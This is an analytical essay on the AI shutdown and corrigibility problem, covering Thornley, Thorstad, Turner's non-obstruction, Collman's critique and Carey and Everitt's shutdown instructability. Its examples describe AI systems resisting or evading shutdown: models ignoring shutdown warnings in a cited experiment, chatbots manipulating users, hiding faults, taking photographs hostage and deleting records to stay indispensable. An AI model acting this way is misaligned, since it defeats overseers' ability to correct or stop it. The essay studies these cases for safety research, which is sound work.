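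Giving one goal absolute priority may have serious drawbacks when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that gives absolute priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive, since driving always carries some risk. They think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences. But if obedience outranks everything else, the robot may keep checking its shutdown button and never get to its task, as Soares and colleagues feared.

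The model also assumes that the person's instruction is fixed before the robot acts. Suppose instead that the robot could influence the instruction, and that it would score 10 on its task if it carried on and 0 if it were switched off. It would be fully obedient whichever instruction she gave, so it would choose by task score and persuade her to let it carry on. The lexicographic order doesn't prevent this, because persuading her isn't disobedience.

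### What a request changes

David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's first theorem describes the wrong preferences. The theorem is about an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, rather than one that has been asked. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it.

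Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

The first is through its beliefs. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 0, carrying on at 10, and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If the request raises that probability to 5%, carrying on is worth about −40, and the agent would rather shut down. This is consistent with the first theorem, which implies that the agent will now choose Cause. Thorstad accepts this because he has dropped the requirement that agents never encourage their own shutdown.

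The second is through what the agent values. An agent that respects people's wishes may not care whether it touched the button when nobody had asked it anything, but it will care whether it defied a request, so it violates indifference to attempted button manipulation. Thorstad says the theorem leads to catastrophe only if one also assumes that the agent will be badly mistaken about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. Thornley argues for the much weaker claim that agents may not always do what people want. Thorstad points out that this is also true of his dog, which is no threat to his life.

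Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish a danger without some such premise. However, his first point helps only if the agent cares about whatever worries the person making the request. It doesn't help with the agents people most need to be able to shut down, such as one that wants only paperclips. That agent would take the request as evidence that people dislike its plan, but not that the plan will produce fewer paperclips.

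Before anyone makes a request, the agent's unconditional preferences still matter, and they may give it a reason to hide something if doing so makes the request less likely. For example, a dog that always obeys "drop it" may still learn to eat where its owner can't see.

Thorstad cites an experiment that illustrates the difference between the two kinds of preference. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept going in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

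Thorstad finds another missing premise in a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training, where one action shuts it down and others lead to states it can keep returning to. Turner's swapping argument applies here too, if the agent is patient enough. The theorem has the same gap as TurnTrout's count, because it depends on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad replies that training teaches general lessons, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

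### The price of not caring how long you run

Thorstad also objects that the proposed solution makes agents worse at their tasks. He discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to satisfy POST in small grid worlds where the agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length.

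Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and collects two. A POST agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5 coins, but it gets a perfect usefulness score because it collects as many coins as possible in each game. If the long game contained 100 coins, the POST agent would average 50.5 while the ordinary agent collected 100, and the POST agent's score would still be perfect. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know this score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

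He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off keeping their money. The mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley had answered a version of this objection in 2025 with the case of a shady character who demands $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing saves the driver $10 whether or not somebody smashes the windscreen. That doesn't justify refusing, because refusing makes a smashed windscreen more likely and the driver would rather pay $10 than lose the windscreen. The POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake.

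This answers the charge of irrationality but not the complaint about performance, because the agent's users may well prefer a longer run. Suppose we relabel the paperclip table so that "Resist" means spending a minute at a charger, which loses one paperclip now but makes it likely that the robot will run for longer. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't recharge, and its owner gets 0.6 fewer paperclips on average. Designers could decide that a flat battery doesn't count, but the agent still won't sacrifice anything to avoid the kinds of shutdown that do, even when its users would want it to.

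## What does non-obstruction ask of an AI, and is it what we want from corrigibility?

The owner of a robot that won't recharge has more reason to care about what she can get done with it running than about whether its preferences are complete. Alex Turner proposed judging AI systems on that basis in 2020, a year before his incoherence result. An AI satisfies what he called non-obstruction if switching it on leaves people no less able to achieve any goal in a chosen set. He argued that people who ask for corrigibility mostly want non-obstruction, and that corrigibility is one way of getting it.

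Turner sets the problem up as a game between a person and an AI. The person moves first and decides whether to switch the AI on. Let *P* be a goal she might have, written as a payoff for each way the game can end, and let pol(*P*) be the plan she would follow if she had that goal. Her attainable utility for *P* is the payoff she can expect from following pol(*P*), given how the AI behaves. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set *S* of goals if, for every *P* in *S*,

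*V*_P(on) ≥ *V*_P(off),

where *V*_P(on) is her attainable utility for *P* with the AI on, and *V*_P(off) is the same with the AI off.

To apply the test, we suppose she has each goal in turn. The result depends on what would actually happen, not on the AI's beliefs or intentions, and the AI needn't be maximising anything. Turner adds that tiny losses shouldn't count, that the comparison should cover a limited period such as a year, and that, strictly, the AI should stay out of her way at every later point in the game, not just when she switches it on. Non-obstruction concerns the person's attainable utility, whereas Turner's attainable utility preservation penalises changes in the AI's own.

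### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

In Turner's example, the game can end in pancakes, donuts or dogs. With the AI off, the person can get donuts or dogs, but she can't make pancakes. With the AI on, the AI picks the ending. Here are payoffs for two goals she might have:

| Goal | Pancakes | Donuts | Dogs | AI off | AI on, makes pancakes | AI on, lets her choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake lover's | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
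| Dog lover's | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

An AI that always makes pancakes raises the pancake lover's attainable utility from 4 to 10 and cuts the dog lover's from 10 to 2. It is non-obstructive if *S* contains only the pancake lover's goal, and obstructive if *S* contains both goals.

Changing which ending the AI provides doesn't prevent obstruction. An AI that always provides donuts obstructs anyone who would rather have dogs, and vice versa. With the AI off, the ending depends on what the person wants, but once the AI is on and has settled on an ending, the person's preference no longer affects it.

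The last column adds a move that Turner's small game leaves out, in which the AI offers to make whatever she likes. With this move, neither goal suffers, even though the AI follows a single policy. Her plan varies with her goal, so an AI that leaves her some control can serve many goals without working out which one is hers. This is Turner's main reason for wanting AI systems that people can correct.

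### A landscape with one spike

Turner pictures a graph with possible goals along the bottom and the person's attainable utility for each goal as the height. He calls this the attainable-utility landscape. One line shows attainable utility with the AI off, and another shows it with the AI on. The AI is non-obstructive if the "on" line is not below the "off" line for any goal in *S*.

With the AI off, we could do moderately well at a wide range of goals if we tried, so Turner draws the "off" line as fairly flat. If the line stands at 10 for making paperclips, for clean air and for music, a powerful AI that maximises paperclips might change those figures to 1,000, 0 and 0. That would be good for anyone who wanted paperclips, but everyone else would have lost control of the future. The landscape has become "spiky", which is bad unless the spike is on the right goal.

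A maximiser does this because pursuing its goal uses resources that other goals need. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research papers and posts, summarises a proof by Simon Zhuang and colleagues. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, all of which require resources from a fixed stock. If the AI's goal leaves out some attributes, maximising that goal drives the omitted attributes to their lowest possible values.

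Suppose a town has 21 units to spend on air, food and music, and each adds the square root of its spending to the town's welfare. An even split gives a total of about 7.9. An AI that knows only about food and music spends 10.5 on each and nothing on air, for a total of about 6.5. The harm depends on how far the neglected attribute can fall. If air could never drop below a comfortable level, the town might be better off.

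The shape of the landscape also depends on people's abilities. A paperclip maximiser would be harmless to people much cleverer than it, because they could stop it or work around it. A calculator obstructs nobody, but an AI that seized power to enforce today's human values would obstruct most goals, even if it got those values right.

### Correctable and obstructive, or neither

Turner says that an AI corrigible enough to satisfy us will generally also be non-obstructive, but an AI can have either property without the other.

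An AI that nobody can modify could still be non-obstructive if it made people richer and better informed, because everyone could then achieve more with it on than off, whatever their goals. Turner also describes an AI that hides somewhere, pays back the little energy it has used, and destroys itself once people build a friendly AI. Nobody can correct this AI, but it leaves people no worse off. He doesn't recommend building such systems. It would be very hard to know in advance that an AI was this benign, so people would still want a way to correct it.

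The opposite case is an AI that accepts every correction but acts too fast for correction to help. A trading program might lose 800 of someone's 1,000 in savings in the ten seconds it takes her to reach the off switch. It stops as soon as she presses the switch, and it never resisted or misled her. But whatever she was saving for, she now has a fifth of the money she would have had with the program off.

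Nayebi later proved a related result for an off-switch game with a single round. An agent can meet the shutdown criteria and still leave the human worse off on average, or violate them and benefit the human. For example, a deferential AI does harm if its supervisor mistakenly approves a plan worth −5, and an AI that disables its switch does good if its plan happens to be worth 5. Nayebi's comparison uses one utility function for the human, so it covers only a single point on Turner's landscape.

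### Blue shoes

Soares and colleagues' second criterion forbids manipulation, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of manipulation. Turner's test rules out some manipulation without needing to define it.

He imagines asking an AI for help with buying shoes. If he would end up with blue shoes no matter which colour he originally wanted, the AI is probably manipulating him. Suppose a buyer's favourite colour is worth 10 to them and any other colour 3. With the AI off, buyers who like blue, red and black all get 10. With it on, all three buy blue shoes, so those who like red and black get only 3. The AI therefore obstructs two of the three goals, and we can tell this without identifying how it manipulated the buyers. A helpful adviser would tell buyers where to find each colour, and their purchases would still depend on their tastes.

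This avoids the loophole in penalties for "deception", because any trick that leaves the person worse off counts.

However, manipulation that leaves her no worse off doesn't count as obstruction. An AI could lie to her that the red shoes had sold out and put enough money in the box to make up for it. Soares and colleagues would object to the lie, but the AI would pass the test unless *S* included a goal such as owning red shoes *and* hearing the truth about them.

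Honest persuasion can also fail the test. If someone wants revenge and an AI talks her out of it with a good moral argument, her attainable utility for revenge falls, so the AI counts as obstructive if revenge is in *S*.

Turner mentions Stuart Armstrong's remark that ruling out manipulation in the strongest sense requires some knowledge of human values. This is because, to be sure that advice is harmless under the test, an AI would need to know how it affects people with each goal, including people who reason badly.

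### Worse off than what?

The inequality compares the AI with its absence, so whether an AI is obstructive depends partly on what would happen without it. If a hostile AI is going to kill everyone next month anyway, an AI that kills everyone first isn't obstructive. If switching on a friendly AI sets off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events, the friendly AI is obstructive. Turner accepts both results because he is measuring the AI's effects rather than its intentions.

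A reader pointed out that if people would respond to a failed start by rebooting the AI, or by switching on another just like it, then "off" soon leads to "on" and the two lines on the graph nearly coincide. Turner answered that the baseline should mean what people could achieve by their own efforts over, say, a month.

Carey and Everitt formalise non-obstruction for shutdown problems and prove that a version of it is equivalent to obedience plus vigilance. Unlike Turner, they compare letting the AI continue with shutting it down after it has already acted. An AI can pass this test by making itself indispensable, for example by deleting a hospital's paper records so that nobody dares to switch it off. Under Turner's baseline, in which the AI never ran, this counts as obstruction if *S* includes the goal of being able to run the hospital without the AI.

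The baseline can also get worse over time. Turner imagines a company releasing a series of programs that each nudge people into clicking on advertisements. No single program makes life much worse, but people gradually lose control over how they spend their time. A weak but well-meaning AI released at the end of this process barely helps, because it has to counteract all the earlier programs, yet it still counts as non-obstructive. Turner proposes comparing against a fixed baseline, such as the early twenty-first century, instead of the world as it was the day before.

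### Which goals, and how well do people pursue them?

No AI can satisfy every conceivable goal, because switching on any AI defeats the goal that nobody ever switches one on. Turner therefore leaves silly goals like this out of *S*. He also thinks people might want an AI to obstruct torturers, so choosing *S* is partly a moral decision.

An AI can help its owner whichever of two opposed goals she has. For example, an AI that gives her a lot of money and then shuts off helps her whether she wants a forest cut down or preserved.

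Money may not help someone who spends it badly. Joe Collman, who wrote a detailed response to Turner's proposal, gives the example of a person who wants to minimise a quantity but whose software has a hidden bug that strips out minus signs. The more money she has, the faster the software maximises the quantity. A useful AI would tell her to wait and fix the bug, but waiting could leave her worse off if her goal were instead to maximise the quantity.

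One could ignore such mistakes by assuming that pol(*P*) is always a good plan for achieving *P*. Collman thinks this makes matters worse. An AI could then arrange the world so that people get everything they want if they act skilfully but lose everything if they make a mistake. It would still count as non-obstructive, because the calculation leaves out mistakes.

Turner replied that people with poor plans would also get bad outcomes from a literally corrigible AI, because they would correct it badly. This is true, but it doesn't justify a test that assumes skilful people. The test has to use people's actual abilities, and nobody knows how to calculate what a real person would do with each of a thousand goals. Turner agrees that this calculation is far out of reach. He also admits that it is unrealistic to assume a person has a definite payoff function, and that non-obstruction may not make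 sense without that assumption.

### Collman's veto

Collman's main objection would stand even if people's abilities were fully known. Non-obstruction allows only changes that leave no goal in *S* worse off, so a small loss for one goal can rule out a change that brings enormous gains for others.

Suppose *S* contains a hundred goals. One AI raises the attainable utility of one goal by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Another lowers the attainable utility of one goal by 1 and raises that of each of the other ninety-nine by 10. Someone who doesn't know which goal is hers would surely choose the second AI, but only the first is non-obstructive.

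Worse, the AI may have to keep useful information to itself. Collman considers two goals, *P* and *Q*, that people can't yet tell apart. They are pursuing a plan that happens to be ideal for *Q* and only 40% as good as it could be for *P*. The AI knows of a compromise:

| | Value for *P* | Value for *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| AI off, current plan | 40 | 100 |
| AI explains the compromise | 90 | 99 |

The figure of 90 is an illustration, since Collman says only that the compromise is much better for *P*. If the AI explains, people will sensibly switch to the compromise, and their attainable utility for *Q* will fall by 1. A strictly non-obstructive AI therefore has to stay silent and let them continue with a plan they may bitterly regret.

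Collman thinks such cases are common because people with powerful technology will probably become very good at optimising and then aim at something too narrow, rather than pursue every goal moderately well. In his comic example, people release an AI too early and it turns the world into a paradise for lovers of 1980s hairstyles. Anyone who really wanted that paradise would do very well with the non-obstructive AI switched off. The non-obstructive AI has to match this result, and might have to take irreversible steps early on because people would otherwise change their minds.

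Turner doubted that the default landscape is so spiky. The "off" line shows how well people would do if they tried their hardest for each goal separately, and he expected them to find reasonable ways of pursuing most goals. He also found it odd that a civilisation would end up with the same hairstyle paradise whatever it valued. Collman replied that he expected many narrower spikes, each covering a few goals that people had confused with one another. This seems more plausible, since it requires only that people sometimes mistake what they want. Turner said his case didn't depend on how spiky the landscape is. He agreed that non-obstruction would preserve any spikes that exist, and that an AI can and should do better, most simply by empowering people whatever their goals.

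After they had talked, Turner suggested a margin. For every goal in *S*, the AI might have to provide at least, say, 98% of the utility that people could have attained without it. Collman agreed that this deals with the likely cases. In the table, the compromise keeps 99% of the value for *Q*, so the AI would be allowed to explain it. The margin would also let an AI persuade people to think for a few thousand years before committing to anything, because the delay would waste some resources, but probably less than 2%.

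But losses within the margin can add up. If thirty-five systems arrive in turn and each keeps 98% of what people could achieve just before it, people end up with about 49% of what they started with. The fixed baseline that Turner proposed for the advertising programs would prevent this, because the second system would already bring the total down to 96%, below the margin. A single goal can also still block a change, though less easily than without the margin. A change that set one goal back by 3% and doubled all the others would fail. Collman wanted a way to calculate the right margin for a given *S*, but he didn't see how to find one.

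He had considered two other repairs. The AI could compare itself with people who had all of its knowledge, so that it gained nothing by keeping them ignorant. He came to think this sets the bar at a level of competence real people don't have. Or the AI could maximise total attainable utility over *S*. This removes the veto altogether, because an AI that adds up gains and losses may ruin one goal completely for the sake of the others. He later decided that this looked nothing like corrigibility.

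Turner also replied that Collman had mistaken the purpose of non-obstruction. He meant it as a way to understand what people want from corrigibility, not as a design for an AI that searches for the best policy subject to the inequality. He compared treating it as a design to treating Kepler's laws as a method of getting to the moon.

That is a fair answer to the worry about hairstyle paradises, which arises only if an AI enforces the inequality. It is a weaker answer to the problem in the table, where the inequality is only used to describe an AI, and classifies one that tells people something useful as obstructive. If the idea is meant to capture why people want corrigibility, it should count that AI as non-obstructive, and without the margin it doesn't.

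### Is "no worse off" enough?

Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, thinks corrigibility offers more than non-obstruction does. If an AI is slow enough, people can correct it to avoid harm, and can also keep correcting it until it does what they want.

Zhuang and colleagues' model supports him. Suppose the town has drifted to 1 unit for air, 4 for food and 16 for music, which is worth 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. An extra unit would now add the most value if spent on air and the least if spent on music, so people give the AI a goal that covers only those two and require it to leave food unchanged. The AI evens them out at 8.5 each, and the total rises to about 7.8. An extra unit would now add the most value if spent on food, so people give the AI a new goal that covers food and air. It evens those out at 6.25 each, and the total rises to about 7.9. Neither goal covered everything people cared about,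 but repeated correction brings the town closer and closer to the best division, which is 7 each.

The result depends on people issuing new goals often enough, knowing where resources would do the most good, and being able to make the AI leave everything else unchanged. Turner accepted that something like Shah's claim probably holds, but before relying on it he wanted to know how clever the people had to be and which goals were at stake. That caution seems right, because the trading program discussed earlier was perfectly correctable but was corrected too late to help.

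Shah would also have preferred to formalise the idea as keeping people's options open. He is drawn to a broader notion of corrigibility, due to the researcher Paul Christiano, on which an AI leaves its user in control. It appeals to him because it describes how a mind might work so that it would behave well in any environment. Turner's definition leaves this out, and his inequality has to be checked again in each environment. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah wrote that non-obstruction is a useful aim if the danger comes from AI systems that maximise the wrong reward, but that he doesn't much like this picture of the danger, though he thought he was probably in the minority.

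### Coherence without correction

TurnTrout's incoherence proof and Thornley's theorems start from how an agent ranks outcomes. Non-obstruction puts no condition on that ranking. A calculator is non-obstructive. So is a VNM-coherent agent that aims only to leave its owner with as much money as it can honestly earn, provided that money helps with every goal in *S* and the agent harms nothing along the way. This agent can even have a state-based utility function, since the owner's bank balance is part of the final state. Non-obstruction would therefore not be anti-natural if "anti-natural" meant "incoherent".

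But the earlier results don't apply to this agent, because it doesn't have to accept correction. If its owner tries to turn it into a gardener while it is still earning, it can refuse and still be non-obstructive, as long as the money it earns buys her at least as good a garden as she could have had without the agent.

That solution isn't available in TurnTrout's environment with the coloured letters. Suppose a person can reach whichever of A, B and C she wants when the agent is off, but the agent does the moving when it is on. An agent that likes B best disables the correction and stays at B, which obstructs anyone who wanted A or C. Unless the agent can find out what she wants and act on it, it has to let her redirect it to any of the three to avoid obstructing her, and TurnTrout's proof rules that out for any colour-blind reward that isn't constant. So the old conflict returns whenever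 correction is the only way for an AI's behaviour to depend on people's goals.

Turner expects most policies that are optimal for some reward to produce spiky landscapes, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry. This is a prediction about which policies strong optimisation selects, and it doesn't follow from the definition of non-obstruction. An AI that passed the test would refute the prediction only if the AI were also a capable planner.

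## Is non-obstruction the same as obeying informed shutdown requests?

Turner's test depends on what a person could achieve under each of many goals, which nobody can calculate for a real person. It looks much easier to check whether an AI stops when a well-informed person tells it to. Carey and Everitt proved that, for shutdown, the two tests are equivalent under certain conditions. The conditions matter because Turner's example of an AI that hides somewhere and later destroys itself is non-obstructive, even though nobody can tell it to stop.

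### A chatbot that some users would rather leave

Carey and Everitt use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An agent chooses the values of some variables, and others record utility. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram gives the probability of everything else and shows what would happen if something forced a variable to a particular value.

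A shutdown problem contains five variables in a chain:

AI's first decision → human's request *H* → AI's second decision → shutdown *S* → human's utility *U*

*H* = 0 means the person asks for shutdown, and *S* = 0 means the AI and any subagents have shut down. Because *S* is separate from the AI's second decision, the model can represent an AI that tries to stop but has left subagents running, or a person who switches the AI off whatever it decides. *U* is the person's utility. The definitions that follow don't assume the AI maximises anything.

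The running example is a chatbot that its designers trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half its users like chatting (*L* = 1) and half don't (*L* = 0). The bot first decides whether to manipulate the user. Without manipulation, users ask for what they want, so *H* = *L*. Manipulation reverses the request. The bot then either keeps the conversation going (*S* = 1) or shuts down (*S* = 0). The user's utility is

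*U* = *S*(2*L* − 1).

A continued conversation is therefore worth 1 to a user who likes chatting and −1 to one who doesn't, while shutdown is worth 0 to both. Here are four policies the bot might follow:

| Policy | User likes chatting | User dislikes chatting | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Asks to go on, bot goes on: 1 | Asks to stop, bot stops: 0 | ½ |
| Respect and invert | Asks to go on, bot stops: 0 | Asks to stop, bot goes on: −1 | −½ |
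| Manipulate and obey | Asks to stop, bot stops: 0 | Asks to go on, bot goes on: −1 | −½ |
| Manipulate and invert | Asks to stop, bot goes on: 1 | Asks to go on, bot stops: 0 | ½ |

The first and last policies give every user the same result, but only the first does what users ask.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let *i* stand for everything the person has observed when she makes her request, and let *U*₀ be the utility she would get if the AI shut down regardless of what she asked. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

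- Obedience: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If something makes the person ask for shutdown, the AI is certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: if E[*U* | *i*] < E[*U*₀ | *i*], then *H* = 0. The person asks for shutdown whenever she can expect to do worse under the AI's policy than under shutdown. She may also ask when she doesn't need to. The AI "ensures vigilance" if this condition holds with probability 1.
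- Caution: E[*U*₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down doesn't leave the person below a neutral level of utility, which counts as 0.

A policy that meets all three is *shutdown instructable*, which is Carey and Everitt's version of corrigibility.

The "do" in the first condition covers requests that nobody actually makes. If every user liked chatting, nobody would ask an honest bot to stop, so a bot that would ignore such a request would behave perfectly despite being disobedient. Carey and Everitt call a policy *weakly* shutdown instructable if it ensures vigilance, is cautious and obeys every request that can actually arise.

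Vigilance depends on the true probabilities given what the person has observed, not on what she believes. If a bot convinces her that a harmful conversation is good for her, she isn't vigilant.

In the table, "respect and obey" meets all three conditions. "Manipulate and obey" fails on vigilance, because users who dislike chatting ask to continue. The two inverting policies fail on obedience, but "manipulate and invert" does ensure vigilance, because its users never do worse than they would under shutdown and so never need to ask for it.

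Obedience and vigilance aren't enough to protect the person, because an AI can make shutting it down harmful. Suppose the bot moves the only copies of a user's family photographs into the chat window, where they will vanish if it shuts down. Her utility is −10 if she loses them and −1 if she continues the conversation. The bot would stop if she asked, and she is vigilant in continuing, since −1 is better than −10. But she is still worse off than the neutral level. Caution rules this policy out because *U*₀ is −10.

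Carey and Everitt's formula for a cautious agent requires only that shutdown cause no loss on average, although they describe such an agent as one that can "always" be shut down without loss. If shutdown would leave one user 10 units worse off and another 10 units better off, the agent counts as cautious, even though the first user can't shut it down without loss.

### Why the three conditions protect the person

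Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the person's expected utility is at least 0, and they prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. Let *A* be the set of situations in which the person can expect to do worse than she would under shutdown.

1. In any situation in *A*, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient AI shuts down. She therefore gets exactly *U*₀.
2. In any other situation, she can expect at least as much as *U*₀, by the definition of *A*.
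3. Averaging over all situations gives E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*₀].
4. By caution, E[*U*₀] ≥ 0, so E[*U*] ≥ 0.

The averaging works because the person makes her observations and her request before the AI's second decision, so forcing a shutdown afterwards doesn't change how likely each situation was.

The first step also implies that *A* is empty. A person who gets exactly *U*₀ isn't doing worse than *U*₀, so the situation can't be in *A*. A vigilant person with an obedient AI therefore never expects to do worse than she would under shutdown, whatever she has observed.

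This is a guarantee against harm, not a promise of help, which is why an agent that always shuts itself down could pass.

### The equivalence theorem

To define non-obstruction for shutdown, Carey and Everitt imagine changing the person's utility function and, with it, the way she makes requests. For example, someone who comes to like chatting may stop asking the bot to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each one,

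E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*₀].

The published definition uses "at least as great", and the theorem holds only with that wording. A person who always asks an obedient AI to shut down gets exactly *U*₀. If the definition required her to get more than *U*₀, even a perfectly obedient AI would count as obstructive.

A change *preserves vigilance* if the person is still vigilant after it in every case where she was vigilant before. Carey and Everitt prove in Theorem 14 that an AI's policy is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if the AI is obedient and ensures vigilance.

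The first direction follows from the earlier proof. Suppose the AI is obedient and ensures vigilance, and then the person changes. She is still vigilant, because the change preserves vigilance. The AI is still obedient, because obedience concerns what it does after she makes a request, regardless of her reasons or how much she values the result. Steps 1 to 3, which don't use caution, then show that she does at least as well as she would under shutdown.

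For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that fails one of the two conditions and construct a person whom it obstructs.

If the AI is disobedient, we can imagine a person who asks for shutdown and suffers a huge loss if the AI carries on. The loss doesn't affect *U*₀, so a large enough loss brings E[*U*] below E[*U*₀]. Carey and Everitt add a request in just one situation where the AI would ignore it, but a person who always asks for shutdown would also work, since such a person is automatically vigilant.

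For example, a chatbot that never manipulates anyone and never stops gives its users an average of 0, the same as shutdown. It isn't obstructive for the users in the original example. But if being kept in an unwanted conversation is worth −10 to a user instead of −1, the average falls to −4.5.

If the AI doesn't ensure vigilance, there are situations where the person should ask for shutdown but may not, and the AI carries on. Suppose that carrying on in those situations leaves her much worse off than before. She should still ask for shutdown in exactly the same situations, so the change preserves vigilance. Again, a large enough loss makes the policy obstructive.

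Suppose an otherwise honest and obedient bot charms one in ten of the users who dislike chatting into staying. If an unwanted conversation has a value of −1, the average is ½ − 0.05 = 0.45, which is better than shutdown. If it has a value of −20, the average is ½ − 1 = −½, which is worse. A rare lapse is enough to fail the test, because the test includes people for whom that lapse is extremely bad.

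### How much the equivalence depends on its conditions

Michael Dennis suggested, in a comment on Turner's post, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt say their theorem partly confirms this. The theorem doesn't contradict Turner's examples of non-obstructive AIs that nobody can correct, because it covers a much larger set of goals.

An AI that ignores everyone but makes them all richer can pass Turner's test if the set of goals he considers contains only goals that money helps with. But the theorem also covers people who would hate an AI to keep running after they told it to stop, and no fixed amount of money would compensate all of them. The theorem therefore shows that obedience is necessary when people might have almost any values. A designer who could justify a narrower set of goals might need less than full obedience.

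The theorem also covers too few people. Suppose a user who liked chatting comes to dislike it but, out of habit, keeps asking the bot to continue. An honest, obedient bot continues, and she ends up worse off than if it had shut down. The theorem excludes this case because the change in her preferences doesn't preserve vigilance. People whose requests no longer match their interests are among those who most need protection, and an AI can satisfy the theorem without protecting them.

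The bot that took the photographs hostage counts as non-obstructive here, as does the AI that deleted the hospital's paper records, because the theorem compares each with shutdown after its first decision.

### Stopping at the right times without being told

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. An AI might instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if, in every situation that can arise,

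E[*U* | *i*] < E[*U*₀ | *i*] implies P(*S* = 0 | *i*) = 1.

Shutdown alignment resembles vigilance, except that it requires the AI to shut down whether or not the person asks. Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, and a policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial.

The "manipulate and invert" bot is shutdown aligned. It manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what she otherwise would, then does the opposite of what she asks, so it continues exactly when she likes chatting. But Carey and Everitt prove that it fails to be non-obstructive for some vigilance-preserving changes. They consider users who only want to be obeyed, and the figures in their proof fit a user who gets 1 if the bot does as she says and −1 if it doesn't. The bot always does the opposite, so users get −1. If it always shut down, it would obey the half who asked it to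 stop and disobey the other half, for an average of 0.

A different change has the same effect without making anyone prefer obedience. Suppose users keep their original values but become immune to the manipulation. The bot then stops when users who like chatting ask to continue, and continues when users who dislike chatting ask it to stop. The average falls from ½ to −½. The change preserves vigilance, because everyone who needs to ask for shutdown does so. An honest, obedient bot would still give them an average of ½.

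The paper's best argument for preferring obedience to alignment is that obedience still works when the AI is wrong about how people make requests, while alignment does not. Both policies work when the AI understands people correctly.

Carey and Everitt also argue that uncertainty can force an aligned AI to be obedient. If the AI doesn't know what a person wants, it can stop at the right times only by letting her make an accurate request and then following it. Manipulate and invert is an exception because the bot can infer from a request to stop that the user likes chatting.

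The idea is sensible, but the theorem based on it, as stated, applies only when nobody ever asks for shutdown. The theorem assumes that if anyone might ask for shutdown, then whatever the AI observes, there is some chance that the person is in a situation where she can expect to do worse than under shutdown. A shutdown-aligned policy never puts her in such a situation, because shutting down would give her exactly *U*₀.

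### What a shutdown-instructable AI may still do

Three of the four criteria that Soares and colleagues set out fit the definition fairly well. An obedient AI assists with shutdown, makes sure the request takes effect, and doesn't leave subagents running. The fourth criterion, non-manipulation, fits less well.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable AI may influence a person's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about matters other than shutdown, provided it also does enough good that letting it continue is still worthwhile. In their example, an AI cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The AI may even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

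They think that such an AI can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This is too strong for withheld information. Suppose a chatbot has a one in ten chance of developing a fault that only it can detect. A conversation is worth −5 to the user if the bot is faulty, 1 if it works, and 0 if she stops it. If the bot never mentions faults, she can expect 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from continuing, so she counts as vigilant even though she never asks it to stop. The bot is also obedient and cautious. But if it told her about the fault, she would ask it to stop in the bad cases, and the average would rise to 0.9. So the bot can meet the definition while hiding the fault to avoid shutdown, provided that continuing is still better for her on average than stopping.

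The test also leaves out intent. A bot that lies to keep a user talking can pass if she sees through every lie and asks to stop when she should. But Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that doesn't *try* to deceive, and even a failed attempt would worry them because it suggests what the AI might do with a more trusting user.

The same bot could therefore pass with one user and fail with another. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) accordingly requires the AI to be obedient and cautious and the human overseer to be vigilant. A certificate that an AI is shutdown instructable would be incomplete without a description of the people who will supervise it.

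### Which designs meet the definition?

Carey and Everitt use their definitions to compare three existing proposals and one of their own.

Utility indifference compensates the AI for being shut down, and causal indifference makes it prepare for each possible request while ignoring its own influence on which request it receives. Both make the AI obey if the penalty for continuing after a shutdown request is large enough, but utility indifference also requires that the AI can still obey after its first decision. Neither method makes the person vigilant, so Carey and Everitt have to assume that an AI with no reason to influence the person's request will leave her able to make that request well.

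That assumption fails if the AI has another reason to manipulate her, as in Carey and Everitt's example of an AI that manipulates its operator for extra reward and then obeys. An indifferent chatbot that earned advertising revenue by flattering people would do the same.

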